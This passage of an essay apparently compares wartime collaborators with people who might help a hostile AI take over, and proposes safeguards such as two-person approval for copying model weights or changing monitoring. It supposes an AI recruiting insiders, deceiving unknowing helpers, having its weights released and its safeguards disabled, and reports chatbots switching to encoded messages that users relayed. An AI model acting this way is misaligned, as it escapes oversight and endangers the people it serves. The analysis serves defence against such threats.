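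But the Germans had already won when they began recruiting. They controlled the police and could protect a criminal from arrest, which was a large part of their appeal to the gang in the rue Lauriston. An AI that had not yet taken power could promise such protection but not provide it. Once it had taken power, it might no longer need human helpers.

Most wartime collaborators also had a party or unit to join, often through friends and relatives. An AI could approach people one at a time, with no meetings, badges or uniforms. Neighbours could not shun recruits they didn't know about, so public disapproval would mainly restrain people who felt guilty or feared discovery. Secrecy would also deprive recruits of the company that drew many people into the Nazi parties. Some might look for it elsewhere, as Lopez's users did when they set up their own online groups.

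*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even without a sudden takeover, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought. In that scenario there would be no occupier, and a manager who automated a department would contribute to the loss without knowingly serving an enemy. The closest wartime parallel is the Belgian factories that kept filling orders, and the people responsible for them were mostly well placed in society.

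The biggest difference may be the number of helpers needed. Germany needed thousands of guards, clerks and soldiers in each country, whereas an AI might need only a few people with the right access. More than a billion people use AI, so if one in 100,000 were willing to help, there would be more than 10,000 volunteers, but nearly all of them would lack that access. If 5,000 people have it, the same rate would give about a 5 percent chance that any of them was willing. If the rate among them were one in 1,000, about five would be willing. The attitudes of a few thousand insiders could therefore matter more than those of a billion users.

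An AI might also avoid knowing helpers. Anyone it approached openly could refuse and raise the alarm, so deceiving people would often be safer. Lopez describes two chatbots whose users copied messages between them. When the chatbots switched to encoded text, which the users presumably couldn't read, the users kept passing it on. If an AI can get such help from people who don't understand what they are doing, its knowing helpers may be mostly volunteers and people who found out by accident.

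### Misfits or insiders

The best argument for expecting a hostile AI's helpers to be marginal people comes from Denmark, where signs of disadvantage were most common among collaborators from the groups that most disapproved of collaboration. Most Americans want humans to stay in control, and helping an AI that was harming people would presumably meet far more disapproval than ordinary AI use does. Those who helped anyway might be unusually isolated, desperate or disturbed. Chatbots can also reach lonely people at any hour and offer them the attention they lack.

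The argument for expecting ordinary or well-placed recruits is that an AI would look for people who could do something useful. It would filter recruits, as the Waffen-SS's entry rules did, but for skill and access. Employers have already selected the people with such access for their ability and reliability. Some move in circles where AI rule is a respectable topic, and if the AI approached them privately, they could help it without giving up their reputations. The known successionists are also mostly successful people, although this is partly because successful people are quoted more often.

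Both arguments could be right about different kinds of help. Marginal people might be over-represented among those who spread an AI's messages or run errands for it, while the few who could release it or disable its safeguards would almost certainly have good jobs. The argument for well-placed recruits is therefore much stronger for the most dangerous kind of help.

If the recruits are likely to be marginal, companies should make chatbots less likely to foster dependence and make human help easier to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. Such work is worth doing for the users' sake, even if none of them would ever have helped a hostile AI. Treating attached users as potential traitors would be a mistake, because it could drive them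 away from the people best able to change their minds.

If the recruits are likely to be well placed, background checks will not be enough, because these people have already passed them. A company could require two people to approve copying a model's weights or changing its monitoring, and keep records that neither of them can alter. The second person should come from another team, since close colleagues may share beliefs. Staff also need a safe way to report that an AI has approached them, even if they at first went along with it, because someone who expects to lose their job for admitting a small favour has a reason to keep quiet and do a larger one.
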